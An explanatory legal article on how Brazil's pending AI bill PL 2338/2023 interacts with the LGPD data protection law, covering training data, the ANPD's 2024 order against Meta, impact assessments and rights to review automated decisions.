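# Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) and the data protection law LGPD: how the two fit together

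## Deciding which law applies: the LGPD, the AI bill or both

Brazil's general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD, Law 13.709/2018), is in force and applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that process personal data. Brazil has no general law on AI yet. The main candidate is PL 2338/2023, a bill that the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 and is still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. A company that launches an AI product in Brazil in December 2026 therefore has duties under the LGPD but none under the bill. It can prepare for the bill, but the text may still change.

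The bill and the LGPD overlap a good deal. The bill refers to the LGPD in about a dozen places and would put the data protection authority, the ANPD, in charge of coordinating AI regulation. But the LGPD applies when someone processes personal data, whereas the bill's rules depend on how someone uses an AI system.

### The LGPD in outline

Article 5 of the LGPD defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, whom it calls the data subject. The controller decides how and why to process the data, and an operator processes it on the controller's behalf. Processing means almost anything done with data, from collection to deletion.

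Under the LGPD, the controller needs a legal basis for each processing operation. Article 7 lists ten, including consent, the performance of a contract and legitimate interest. Article 11 has a stricter list for sensitive data, such as health or biometric data, which excludes legitimate interest. Data subjects can demand access to their data, correction and, in some cases, deletion. The ANPD enforces these rules.

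These definitions don't depend on the technology, so the LGPD covers both spreadsheets and neural networks. Article 4 excludes some processing, and the important exclusion for AI is processing solely for public security, national defence or criminal investigation.

### The bill in outline

*Complementação de Voto*, the opinion that Senator Eduardo Gomes filed as the Senate's rapporteur on 3 December 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from the data it receives how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition depends on the system's purpose, not on whether it uses personal data.

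Article 13 bans some purposes, including autonomous weapons, illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities, and the prediction of crime from a person's traits or past behaviour. It also bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions such as criminal investigations, missing persons and arrests. Article 14 lists twelve high-risk purposes, including student selection, recruitment and border control. All other systems carry lighter duties, except that Articles 29 to 33 set separate rules for developers of general-purpose and generative models.

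Regulators could extend the high-risk list using eleven criteria in Article 15, such as how reversible the harm is and whether the system significantly affects a vulnerable group. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of civil society organisations, reads the list of bans as open to additions too. The text doesn't seem to support that reading, since the power in Article 15 covers only high-risk systems.

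The bill places its duties on developers, who build a system to market it or use it in their own service; distributors, who pass it on; and deployers, who use it in their own name or for their own benefit. These roles do not match those in the LGPD. Suppose a software firm sells a CV-screening tool to a supermarket chain. Under the bill, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. Under the LGPD, the chain is the controller of the applicants' data. The firm may be the chain's operator, or it may have no role in relation to that data if the tool runs on the chain's own servers and the firm never sees a CV. The firm may well be a controller itself for the data it used to train the tool.

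The bill and the LGPD also differ in whom they protect. The bill protects the "affected person", which includes groups and people whom a system affects only indirectly. Someone can be an affected person even if the system holds no data about them.

### Where the bill stands

A Senate commission of jurists drafted the bill in 2022, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. RedeGN's opinion piece *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* described the bill as reflecting the jurists' views. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) aimed to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. By December 2024, Article 1 also listed responsible innovation and competitiveness, in line with the general direction of Gomes's revisions.

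The Senate approved a slightly different text from the one that Gomes filed on 3 December. The official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the committee adopted a later version on 5 December and accepted amendment 157. That amendment proposed a new article leaving the regulation of online content to specific legislation where freedom of expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. The article numbers given here are from the 3 December text, so those near the end of the bill may have shifted. On 10 December the full Senate approved the bill with one recorded change of wording, in Article 44, and four senators voted against.

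The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee through an *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) named Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and scheduled public hearings from June to September 2025. The committee's events continued after September, and *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes) summarised a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November.

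In June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Motta also wanted to talk with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

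On 1 October 2026 the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There is no sign of a vote on it since. The Chamber has passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* (3 December 2026).

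Motta's interest in a prior agreement makes sense because, without one, the Chamber could spend months amending the bill only for senators to restore their own version. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, the Chamber is the reviewing house. If it approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president for signature or veto. If it rejects the text, Congress shelves the bill. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject the Chamber's changes but cannot write new ones.

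Under Article 79, the AI bill would generally take effect 730 days after publication. The bans and the rules for general-purpose and generative models would apply after 180 days, and most of the provisions on supervision would apply immediately.

The LGPD already requires a legal basis, transparency and security when an AI system processes personal data. Startupi called the present situation a regulatory vacuum, which is not true of these systems. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, was more accurate in its complaint that the lack of a specific framework creates legal uncertainty.

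### What the bill takes from the LGPD

The bill is structured much like the LGPD. Both open with a list of foundations, then require "good faith" and adherence to a list of principles, in almost the same wording. Both lists of principles include transparency, prevention, non-discrimination and accountability. Both texts give individuals rights that they can enforce before an authority or in court. Both also rely on a document in which a company analyses risks and records its countermeasures: the data protection impact report in the LGPD and the algorithmic impact assessment in the bill.

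The bill copies parts of the LGPD. Its Article 40, on codes of good practice, follows Article 50 of the LGPD nearly word for word, including the phrases "educational actions" and "internal mechanisms of supervision". The sanctions are also similar. Article 52 of the LGPD allows fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, with a ceiling of R$50 million per infringement. Article 50 of the bill uses the same two figures but joins them with "or", so it is unclear whether the R$50 million still caps the 2%. Without that cap, a large bank or platform could face a much larger fine.

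The bill also refers to the LGPD by name. The table lists these references and Article 2 IX, which mentions data protection without naming the LGPD.

| Article of the bill | Subject | Link to the LGPD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 §1(c) | Research and testing before launch | Mostly outside the bill, but the LGPD applies |
| 2 IX | Foundations of the bill | Lists privacy, data protection and informational self-determination |
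| 5 II | Rights of every affected person | Includes the data subject's rights under the LGPD |
| 13 §2 | Permitted real-time biometric identification | LGPD principles and rights apply "where applicable" |
| 22 I | High-risk systems in the public sector | Access to databases and data portability under the LGPD |
| 27 | Algorithmic impact assessment | Companies may carry it out jointly with the LGPD's impact report |
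| 30 IV | General-purpose and generative models with systemic risk | Developers must handle personal data in line with the LGPD |
| 44 | Public database of high-risk AI | The database must comply with the LGPD |
| 46 | The ANPD as coordinator | New tasks leave its LGPD powers intact |
| 49 IX and §1 | Access to data for research and audits | Data protection and security under the LGPD |
| 50 §3 | Sanctions | The bill's penalties do not replace the LGPD's |

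Most of these references only confirm that the LGPD continues to apply. Article 13 §2, on biometric identification by police and courts, is less clear, because much of that work falls under the LGPD's exclusion for public security and criminal investigation. The words "where applicable" leave open whether the bill would extend LGPD principles to police work or merely repeat that they do not apply to it. The article does specifically mention protection against discrimination and review of the algorithm's inference by the responsible official.

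### A test of two questions

If the Chamber passes the bill as it stands, a company would first check that Article 13 does not prohibit its use of AI, since no legal basis under the LGPD can make a prohibited system lawful. It would also check that the bill covers the system. Article 1 excludes purely private, non-economic use, systems exclusively for national defence, and services that only store or transport data.

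After that, two questions settle most cases: whether the system processes personal data and whether its use is high-risk. If it processes personal data, the LGPD applies unless one of that law's own exclusions does. If the use is high-risk, the bill's more demanding requirements apply, including documentation, testing and an impact assessment. If the use is not high-risk, the bill's provisions that still apply are mainly the general rights in Article 5 and the duty in Article 17 to keep systems secure and respect those rights.

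Both the LGPD and the AI bill cover the supermarket chain's CV-screening tool. CVs are personal data, and Article 14 III of the bill lists recruitment and candidate screening as high-risk uses. The chain needs a legal basis under the LGPD for processing the CVs, and it must also meet the bill's duties for deployers of high-risk systems.

An online shop that suggests products from each customer's purchase history processes personal data, but this use of AI is not on the bill's high-risk list, so the LGPD applies in full and the bill imposes few obligations. Social media feeds would have been a harder case a few weeks before the Senate's vote, because the draft then listed AI in internet applications as high-risk. Gomes removed that entry as excessively generic, and amendment 157 followed two days later.

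If a water utility uses an AI system to open and close valves according to pressure readings from its pipes, only the bill applies, because the readings do not relate to people. The use is high-risk under Article 14 I if a failure could injure people and interrupt an essential service. If the utility adds readings from household meters, the LGPD also applies, because water consumption in a home can reveal when its residents are there.

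If a steel mill uses a camera to find cracks in sheet metal, the LGPD does not apply as long as no workers appear in the pictures. The AI bill requires little for such a system beyond basic security.

Cases like the water utility are probably rare. LGPD Brasil's *Audiência pública destaca regulação da IA e preocupação com a proteção* quotes a speaker at a public hearing who said that many of the bill's high-risk uses, such as employment, border control and health, involve personal data, and that the line between personal and non-personal data is very fluid. Under Article 12 of the LGPD, for example, anonymised data become personal data again if someone can reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort. A company that concludes it uses no personal data should therefore be able to explain why.

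It can be hard to tell whether a system is high risk. Article 14 exempts a system that performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the outcome, so a program that only files CVs by date would not be high risk. Article 14 IV covers access to "essential" private services but does not define them, so it is unclear whether a consumer loan would count. Sectoral authorities, such as the Central Bank for banking, would draw up more precise lists.

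Companies could also classify their own systems through a preliminary assessment. Citing economic freedom, Gomes changed this from an obligation to a good practice for all but developers of general-purpose and generative models. This is an odd choice, because the risk class determines a company's duties, and a company that skips the assessment and guesses wrong would still be in breach.

### Does Article 5 II add anything?

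Article 5 of the bill gives rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk level. Item II is the right to privacy and data protection, "in particular" the rights of data subjects under the LGPD. The online shop's customers would therefore have a right of access to their data under both the LGPD and the bill.

For those customers, the repetition makes no substantive difference, because the LGPD already covers AI and the bill grants the rights "under the terms of" the LGPD, with all its conditions. In August 2026, a Chamber committee approved a similar clarification in another bill, PL 6706/25, which would state in Brazil's internet law that data protection rules also cover data used by AI systems, as Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reported. Nothing in the LGPD's definitions supports doubt about whether it covers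 AI, although the committee's approval can be read as a sign of such doubt.

One area where item II could matter is police work. A system that searches large datasets for patterns of criminal behaviour is high-risk under Article 14 IX, but the LGPD largely excludes criminal investigation. Item II covers data protection in general and mentions the LGPD's rights only "in particular", so a court could find that it protects people where the LGPD does not. The gain would be modest, since data protection has been a fundamental right under the Constitution since 2022.

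Which law applies also affects enforcement. The LGPD places duties on controllers and operators, whereas Article 17 of the bill requires developers, distributors and deployers to respect the rights of affected persons. A developer who never handles the data might therefore have to build a system that lets its customers answer access requests. Because Article 50 penalizes any breach of the bill's rules, a deployer who ignores such a request could be fined under both laws. The authority would have to take into account any final penalty already imposed for the same act, but the bill does not rule out a second penalty.

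## Before launch: training data and impact assessments

The AI bill would hardly apply to a software firm that is still building its CV-screening tool. Article 1 §1(c) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Under the same provision, the LGPD still applies to this work, as do consumer, environmental and copyright law. Until launch, therefore, the LGPD rather than the bill governs the personal data in the firm's training set.

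### Where the research exclusion ends

An earlier draft was less clear. Senator Efraim Filho objected that it freed some of the excluded activities from the LGPD and the other laws, which he said would be flagrantly unconstitutional, and Gomes accepted his amendment. Gomes rejected a wider exemption for scientific research and open formats because he thought the exclusion was already broad enough. The Chamber's version numbers these items differently. *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), a set of proposals from the research and advocacy organisation Data Privacy Brasil, quotes the defence exclusion as item II, so the research exclusion is presumably item III.

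The exclusion does not cover testing in real conditions. The bill does not apply if the firm runs its tool on old CVs in its own office, but it does apply if the supermarket chain lets the tool sort live applications for a month, even though nobody has bought the tool yet. The bill does not define real conditions, and some cases are unclear, such as a trial in which the tool scores live applications but recruiters never see the scores.

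The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Article 13, which bans developing prohibited systems as well as using them. A company still developing such a system could argue that the bill does not yet apply to it.

### Finding a legal basis for training

The LGPD's legal basis for research is narrower than the bill's exclusion. Only research bodies, which the LGPD defines as public or non-profit institutions, can rely on Article 7 IV. A company that trains a commercial product needs another basis.

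Consent is seldom practical for a large training set, because the developer would have to ask each person to consent to a specific purpose, and anyone could withdraw later. The contract basis covers only processing that a contract with the data subject requires, and handling a job application does not require training software. Most commercial developers therefore have to rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis.

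Under Article 10 of the LGPD, a legitimate interest must arise from a concrete situation. The controller may use only the data it strictly needs, must respect people's legitimate expectations, and must be open about what it is doing. Suppose the supermarket chain hands the software firm ten years of CVs. Few people applying for a supermarket job would have expected their CVs to help build a product for other employers, so the firm would need a good justification for that use before training on them.

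CVs can also contain sensitive data, such as a disability or trade union membership. Article 11 of the LGPD rules out legitimate interest as a basis for processing this data, so in practice the firm would have to remove it or obtain specific consent.

Personal data are still personal data when anyone can read them online. Under Article 7 §3 of the LGPD, the controller must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making them available. Article 7 §4 removes the need for consent when people have manifestly made their own data public, but they keep their other rights. Under §7, a controller can reuse public data for a new purpose only if that purpose is legitimate and specific, and "training AI" is probably too vague on its own.

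The firm could avoid these rules by anonymising the CVs, as long as nobody can reverse the process with reasonable effort. Under Article 12, reasonable effort depends on factors such as cost, time and available technology, so a dataset that is anonymous today may not be in five years. Deleting the names would not be enough, since a former employer, a graduation year and a small town can together identify someone.

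### Objection and deletion after training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, a little with each example. One person's CV therefore influences many parameters, and the model has no separate record of it to delete. The developer can remove the person's data from the training set and retrain the model, which is thorough but expensive for a large model. The developer can also try "machine unlearning", a group of methods for removing an example's influence without full retraining, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. A third option is to filter the model's output, which hides the data but leaves the parameters unchanged.

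Article 18 of the LGPD gives people the right to have their data deleted in some cases, including when the controller has processed it unlawfully. The LGPD does not specify whether a trained model contains personal data, so it is unclear whether the right to deletion extends to the model.

Objections are easier to honour before training, but the right to object is weak. Data Privacy Brasil argues that companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta changed their terms to train on users' data by default, relying on legitimate interest, and that users face an insurmountable obstacle when they try to object. Part of the problem is the wording of the LGPD, since Article 18 §2 allows people to object to processing that is not based on consent only if the controller has breached the law. A company that believes its legal basis is sound can therefore refuse an objection, although the ANPD's guide on legitimate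 interest treats the right to object as essential.

Data Privacy Brasil wants Article 5 of the AI bill to include a right to object to the use of personal data in training, without that condition. The idea is sensible, but Article 5 may be the wrong place for it. The bill does not apply to development before launch, so the right might take effect only once the model exists, when an objection is hardest to honour. Congress would also have to adjust the research exclusion.

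### The order against Meta

The ANPD's best-known decision on training data concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. On 22 May 2024, Meta announced on its Brazilian blog that it might use public posts, photos and captions for its generative AI features. Users could opt out, but the process took several clicks, according to The Brazilian Report (2024).

On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy on AI training and to stop processing personal data for that purpose. Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data for Meta AI* (2024) explained that the order covered all Meta products and extended to people who did not use them. Non-users are affected because their faces and names appear in other people's posts.

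The ANPD had four main objections:

- Meta relied on legitimate interest, which cannot justify the use of sensitive data, and posts and photos often reveal such data. People who had shared things with friends, sometimes years earlier, also had little reason to expect this use.
- Meta had not explained the change clearly enough.
- Meta had made it too hard to object.
- The training data could include children's posts and pictures, without adequate safeguards.

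This was a preventive measure, not a final ruling. According to Rede Onda Digital, the ANPD cited an imminent risk of serious harm to fundamental rights that would be irreparable or hard to repair. That reasoning makes sense for training, because data is hard to remove from a finished model. Digital Watch's *Brazil halts Meta’s new privacy policy for AI training, citing serious privacy* reported Meta's reply that its practices were transparent and complied with Brazilian law, and that the decision would hamper innovation and delay the benefits of AI.

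The fine for non-compliance was R$50,000 (about US$9,000) a day, or roughly R$18 million a year, which is very little for Meta. The suspension probably put more pressure on the company than the fine did.

On 30 August 2024 the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form to users and non-users, and wait 30 days after the notifications before training. It could not use data from accounts of people under 18 until the ANPD reached a final decision.

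The ANPD thus let Meta train on adults' public posts without asking for consent. The lesson for other developers is to give clear notice, offer an easy way to object and leave people enough time to object before training starts. A year later, Data Privacy Brasil complained that the ANPD had not done enough against several large companies doing the same thing.

### Later action and other bills

In a 2026 technical note on Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, the ANPD said that new risks to LGPD rights come from the intensive use of personal data in training and from the ability of such systems to generate images, voices and text that imitate real people.

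The ANPD's *Relatório de Instrução (PUB) Nº 2/2026/CGS/SFI* (2026) deals with the processing of children's data without a valid legal basis under Article 7. The penalties are a fine, deletion of the data and an additional daily fine. If the ANPD applied the same approach to a training set, it would have to decide whether deletion extends to the model trained on it.

Two other bills in the Chamber touch on training data. PL 6706/2025, deputy Amom Mandel's bill on data used by AI systems, would change little for developers because the LGPD already applies to training. A consumer bill that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved in June 2026 could matter more because it includes data deletion and audits against algorithmic discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

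### Article 30: lawful data as a condition of launch

The AI bill does not cover most training before launch, but Article 30 sets requirements for the data used in that training by developers of general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk. Under item IV, they may process and incorporate only datasets collected and processed in line with legal requirements, including the LGPD where the data are personal. Item V requires them to publish a summary of the training data, with details left to regulation. The bill's copyright section separately restricts training, although the Chamber may remove it, according to *Indicação 76/2026* (2026) from the Brazilian bar institute (IAB).

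If a company trains a large chatbot on forum posts without a valid legal basis, it breaches only the LGPD while the chatbot is in development. If it then launches the chatbot commercially and the model carries systemic risk, it also breaches Article 30 of the AI bill and could face penalties under both laws. The company could not easily fix the problem just before launch, because the model would already have learned from the posts.

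Item IV also covers datasets from outside suppliers. If a data broker scraped the posts unlawfully and sold them to the company, the company would have incorporated unlawfully collected data. A developer should therefore ask its suppliers for evidence of how they obtained the data and keep that evidence.

Many developers fall outside Article 30. The CV-screening firm is one of them because its tool has a single purpose, even though the use is high-risk. Article 30 also doesn't cover developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk or developers who release a model for non-commercial purposes. An open-source licence does not by itself exempt a developer. Developers outside Article 30 must still comply with the LGPD.

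The boundary is vague, however, because the bill defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights and sets no threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Developers would make the first judgement in the preliminary assessment that Article 29 requires, and the ANPD could simplify or waive duties later. In *PL 2338* (2024), its comments on an earlier draft, the ANPD had proposed simplifying the definitions to a single category of general-purpose AI, partly because a term like "generative AI" might become outdated. Gomes adopted the ANPD's definition of general-purpose systems almost unchanged but kept generative AI as a separate category.

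Industry wanted narrower duties. The National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta were among the bill's opponents before the Senate vote, according to Brasil de Fato. Several senators proposed limiting the rules for general-purpose and generative AI to high-risk systems. Gomes refused on the grounds that the text already confined them to systems with systemic risk. Article 30 does, but Article 31 requires every developer of commercial generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that the bill might create uncertainty instead of the predictability it promises. On training data, this criticism seems fair as long as nobody knows which models carry systemic risk or how detailed the summary must be.

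Individuals also can't learn from a summary whether their own data are in the training set. PL 6237/2025, a government bill of December 2025 that would set up the SIA, would give two authorities further powers (text reproduced in Marques Junior, 2025). Under Article 5 VII, the ANPD could ask public bodies that develop or use high-risk AI about the scope and nature of their training data, and then issue recommendations. This power does not cover private companies. Under Article 11, the competition authority Cade could order developers of high-risk systems to give it access to their training, validation and test data if it needs them to investigate concrete signs of a competition offence. Article 11 does not mention the LGPD, but developers would still have to comply with the LGPD when handing over personal data.

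### Testing for bias without sensitive data

Article 18 of the AI bill requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take measures against discriminatory bias. Deployers must also check results for possible unlawful discrimination. Testing whether a CV-screening tool rejects Black applicants more often than white ones requires knowing or estimating the applicants' race. Race is sensitive data under the LGPD, so legitimate interest can't be the legal basis for processing it. Testing for sex or age bias is easier, because neither is on the LGPD's list of sensitive data.

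The ANPD recognised part of this problem in its 2024 comments. The draft then banned public bodies from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity in biometric systems unless a rule expressly allowed it. The ANPD proposed deleting the ban, arguing that the law should prohibit unlawful discrimination based on such data, not the processing itself. The December 2024 text no longer contains the ban. Its removal helps with testing facial recognition, where a test that ignores skin colour could miss the most serious errors, but the test still needs a legal basis.

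The European Union's AI Act expressly allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. The Brazilian bill has no such provision. The best legal basis for this use in Brazil may be Article 11 II(a) of the LGPD, which permits the processing of sensitive data without consent if it is indispensable for meeting a legal or regulatory obligation. Article 18 of the bill could impose such an obligation once it is in force.

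This argument is weaker before launch, when the duty does not yet apply and the test would be most useful. A firm could ask volunteers for specific consent, though they may differ from ordinary applicants. Estimating race from names or photographs does not avoid the LGPD's stricter rules, which also cover processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person. A short clause in the bill on bias testing would be better than leaving each developer to work this out.

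### Two impact documents

A developer of a high-risk system may need both an algorithmic impact assessment under the AI bill and a data protection impact report under the LGPD.

| | Algorithmic impact assessment | Data protection impact report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-risk system or use | Request from the ANPD, including where the controller relies on legitimate interest |
| Author | Developer or deployer that puts the system on the market | Controller |
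| Timing | Before launch, with regular updates | No general deadline in the LGPD; the ANPD recommends preparing it before high-risk processing |
| Content | Risks and benefits for fundamental rights, countermeasures and their effectiveness | Types of data, methods of collection and security, measures against risks |
| Recipient | Sectoral authority | ANPD |
| Publication | Conclusions, except trade secrets | No general duty, but the ANPD can ask public bodies to publish |

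The algorithmic assessment is broader because it covers harm to people whose data the system does not hold. An assessment of the water utility's valve controls would examine what happens to households if the supply fails. The algorithmic assessment also continues after launch. Under Article 25 §7, a company that discovers an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights must immediately inform the sectoral authority and the other companies involved.

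If a company has to prepare a data protection report, Article 27 of the bill lets it carry out the algorithmic assessment jointly with that report. Read strictly, this would rarely apply before launch, because the LGPD seldom requires a report until the ANPD asks for one. But neither text seems to stop a company from combining the two voluntarily.

For the CV-screening tool, a joint document could use a single system description, data inventory, and analysis of discrimination and security. It would still need separate parts on the legal basis for processing personal data under the LGPD and on effects that do not depend on personal data. The company would also have to prepare a public version of the algorithmic impact assessment's conclusions that leaves out security details from the data protection report.

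Article 27 is less helpful when the two duties fall on different companies. The software firm must assess its high-risk tool under the bill, while the supermarket chain is the controller of the applicants' data. The firm can ask the chain for information under Article 25 §2, but it cannot write the chain's data protection report without the chain's involvement. It is also unclear whether the chain needs its own algorithmic assessment, since Article 25 refers to deployers that put a system on the market and the chain only uses it. The two companies should agree in their contract who writes each document.

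The format may also vary by sector. Article 25 requires the ANPD to set general criteria for the algorithmic assessment and decide how often companies must update it, but also gives sectoral authorities power over both. Data Privacy Brasil wants to remove the sectoral authorities' power to regulate the procedure. That would make a joint template easier to design, because the ANPD already receives LGPD reports and could align the algorithmic assessment with them.

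## Answering a person who challenges an AI decision

Once the supermarket chain starts using its CV-screening tool, some rejected applicants will ask why they were rejected, and a few will demand that the chain review the decision. Today the chain's duties to them come mainly from Article 20 of the LGPD. The AI bill would add stronger rights in Articles 6 to 11, but only for high-risk systems.

### Article 20 of the LGPD

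Article 20 of the LGPD lets data subjects request a review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and affect their interests. These expressly include decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. The right also covers automated processing without AI, such as a spreadsheet formula that rejects every applicant with less than two years' experience.

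If an applicant asks, the chain must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, within the limits of trade secrecy. If the chain withholds the information as a trade secret, the ANPD may audit the processing for discrimination. This is a modest remedy for the applicant, because the ANPD is free not to audit, and the applicant might never learn why the tool rejected the CV, even after a thorough audit.

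Article 20 sets no deadline for the review, does not define what it involves, and does not require a human to carry it out. The chain could run the CV through the same tool again, which would probably give the same answer unless someone had corrected the data.

### How the human reviewer disappeared

The LGPD required a human reviewer when it became law in August 2018. That December, President Michel Temer removed the words "by a natural person" through Provisional Measure 869, a type of decree that takes effect at once but needs Congress's approval to last. When Congress turned the measure into Law 13.853 in 2019, it restored the human reviewer in a new paragraph. The new requirement was more flexible because the ANPD would have set the details according to the organisation's nature and size and the volume of data it processed.

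President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019. In his veto message, he argued that human review of every solely automated decision would make the business models of many companies, especially startups, unviable. He also predicted that it would harm credit risk analysis and the supply of consumer credit, affecting inflation and monetary policy. Congress let the veto stand.

The veto message's argument about inflation seems far-fetched because it applies to a much more rigid rule than the one Congress had passed. Lenders would have had to review only the decisions that customers challenged, and the ANPD could have lightened the duty for small companies.

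### The missing ANPD rules

In November 2024 the ANPD gave the public another 50 days, until 24 January 2025, to comment on AI and the review of automated decisions under Article 20. In a technical note on the replies, the ANPD (2025) said it was legally obliged to regulate the LGPD, and Article 20 in particular.

In one reply, the technology industry association Brasscom (2025) urged the ANPD to distinguish between complex systems, AI systems and AI models before regulating any of them. The distinction matters less for Article 20 than for the AI bill, because Article 20 covers every kind of automated processing.

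The ANPD has still not issued the rules. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores*, reported that by October 2026 the agency had completed or closed only two of the 19 items on its 2025–2026 agenda. Data subjects' rights and AI were among the unfinished topics. Both came up again in September, when the ANPD (2026) asked for comments on its agenda for 2027 and 2028.

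The ANPD checked whether 56 organisations had a data protection officer and a contact channel for data subjects. According to Queiroz, 27 came into full compliance, eight received notices, and 21 faced sanction proceedings because they had not answered the ANPD's requests. Organisations that do not answer the regulator are also unlikely to review a rejected applicant's challenge carefully.

### What the bill would add

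The original AI bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), gave people the right to contest AI decisions and predictions that had legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. It also included a right to human participation in AI decisions. In the December 2024 text, these rights depend instead on whether the system is high-risk.

Article 6 of that text gives people affected by a high-risk system the right to an explanation of its decisions, recommendations and predictions, and the right to contest them and request a review. Item III adds a right to human review, but mentions only decisions. National Congress (2024), an English translation of the text after the plenary vote, has the same provisions in Articles 6 to 11.

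The explanation must respect trade secrets but still contain sufficient, adequate and intelligible information. Under Article 7, it must be provided free of charge, in simple language and within a reasonable time, which depends on the system's complexity and the number of companies involved. The ANPD would set the deadlines and could create a simpler procedure, taking into account the needs of small companies and startups.

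The right to human review applies "taking into account the context, risk and state of the art of technological development". This wording gives companies a lot of discretion. A company could argue that the context makes a human reviewer unnecessary, and it is unclear why the state of technology should affect whether a person reviews a file. Article 6 §2 limits this discretion somewhat by requiring companies always to take effective and proportionate measures.

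Senator Mecias de Jesus's amendment 169 would have further limited the rights in Article 6 by making them subject to trade secrets, good faith, reasonableness, technical feasibility, relevance to the context and usefulness. Gomes rejected it because he considered the existing conditions balanced. That was sensible, since under the amendment a company could have refused an explanation just by claiming it was not useful.

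Article 9 requires companies to tell people how to exercise their rights, and under Article 10 the ANPD issues general guidelines with the sectoral authorities. Article 11 lets people go to the competent administrative body or to court, individually or collectively. Collective action could matter a good deal in recruitment, because one rejected applicant can rarely show that a tool treats a group unfairly.

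### Reviewing a decision and supervising a system

Article 8 of the bill deals with human supervision, which means that people can understand a high-risk system, interpret its results and intervene while it operates. Supervision is easy to confuse with human review, in which someone reconsiders a particular decision after an affected person has challenged it.

Article 8 exempts companies from providing human supervision if it is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they must then adopt effective alternatives. This exemption does not mention review. If a system decides thousands of applications for a public benefit every hour, nobody could watch each decision as it happens, but an official could still examine the few hundred that applicants contest. A company might argue that the word "context" in Article 6 extends the exemption to review, but the bill's structure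 weighs against that reading.

Article 23 II places an additional duty on public bodies that use high-risk systems. They must guarantee citizens an easy and effective way to obtain a human explanation and human review of decisions that have relevant legal effects or significantly affect their interests. The competent official must carry out the review. The item has no qualifiers about context, risk or technology, so someone denied a welfare benefit by the state would have a firmer right than someone denied a job by a supermarket. The same duty applies to companies that run public services.

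| | LGPD, Article 20 | AI bill, Articles 6 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Data subject | Affected person or group |
| Whom they ask | Controller | Companies responsible for the high-risk system; the bill does not clearly divide the task between developer and deployer |
| Which outputs | Decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data | Decisions, recommendations and predictions of high-risk systems |
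| Must a human review? | No | Yes, for decisions, depending on context, risk and the state of the art |
| Time limit | None in Article 20 | "Reasonable" time for explanations; none for reviews |
| Trade secrets | Limit the information, but withholding it can lead to an ANPD audit | Limit the explanation, which must still be sufficient and intelligible |

### Who falls through the gaps

The biggest gap in Article 20 of the LGPD is that it covers only decisions made "solely" by automated processing. If a human makes the decision with help from a computer, the article gives the data subject no right to a review. The AI bill closes much of this gap for high-risk systems because it also covers recommendations and predictions. However, Article 14 of the bill exempts uses in which the system does not influence the outcome, so a company may be tempted to describe an influential score as background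 information.

Article 20 of the LGPD also does not apply when a system uses no personal data. If the water utility's valve controls repeatedly reduce the pressure in one neighbourhood, for example, the residents have no right to a review under the LGPD. But if the system is high-risk under the bill, they could ask for an explanation as an affected group.

When an automated decision is not high-risk, such as the online shop automatically blocking a customer's account on suspicion of fraud, Article 20 of the LGPD gives the customer a right to a review but doesn't require a human to do it. The bill would add only the general rights in Article 5, which include the right to information about interactions with AI, the right to have unlawful bias corrected, and the data protection rights in item II. The information could be useful, since people seldom challenge an automated decision if they don't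 know that a machine made it.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose the CV-screening tool gives an applicant 41 points out of 100 and automatically rejects everyone below 60. Under the LGPD, the applicant can ask the supermarket chain for the criteria behind the decision and for a review. The chain should check that it holds the right data, explain what the tool assessed and reconsider the result. It could do all this without a human reviewer.

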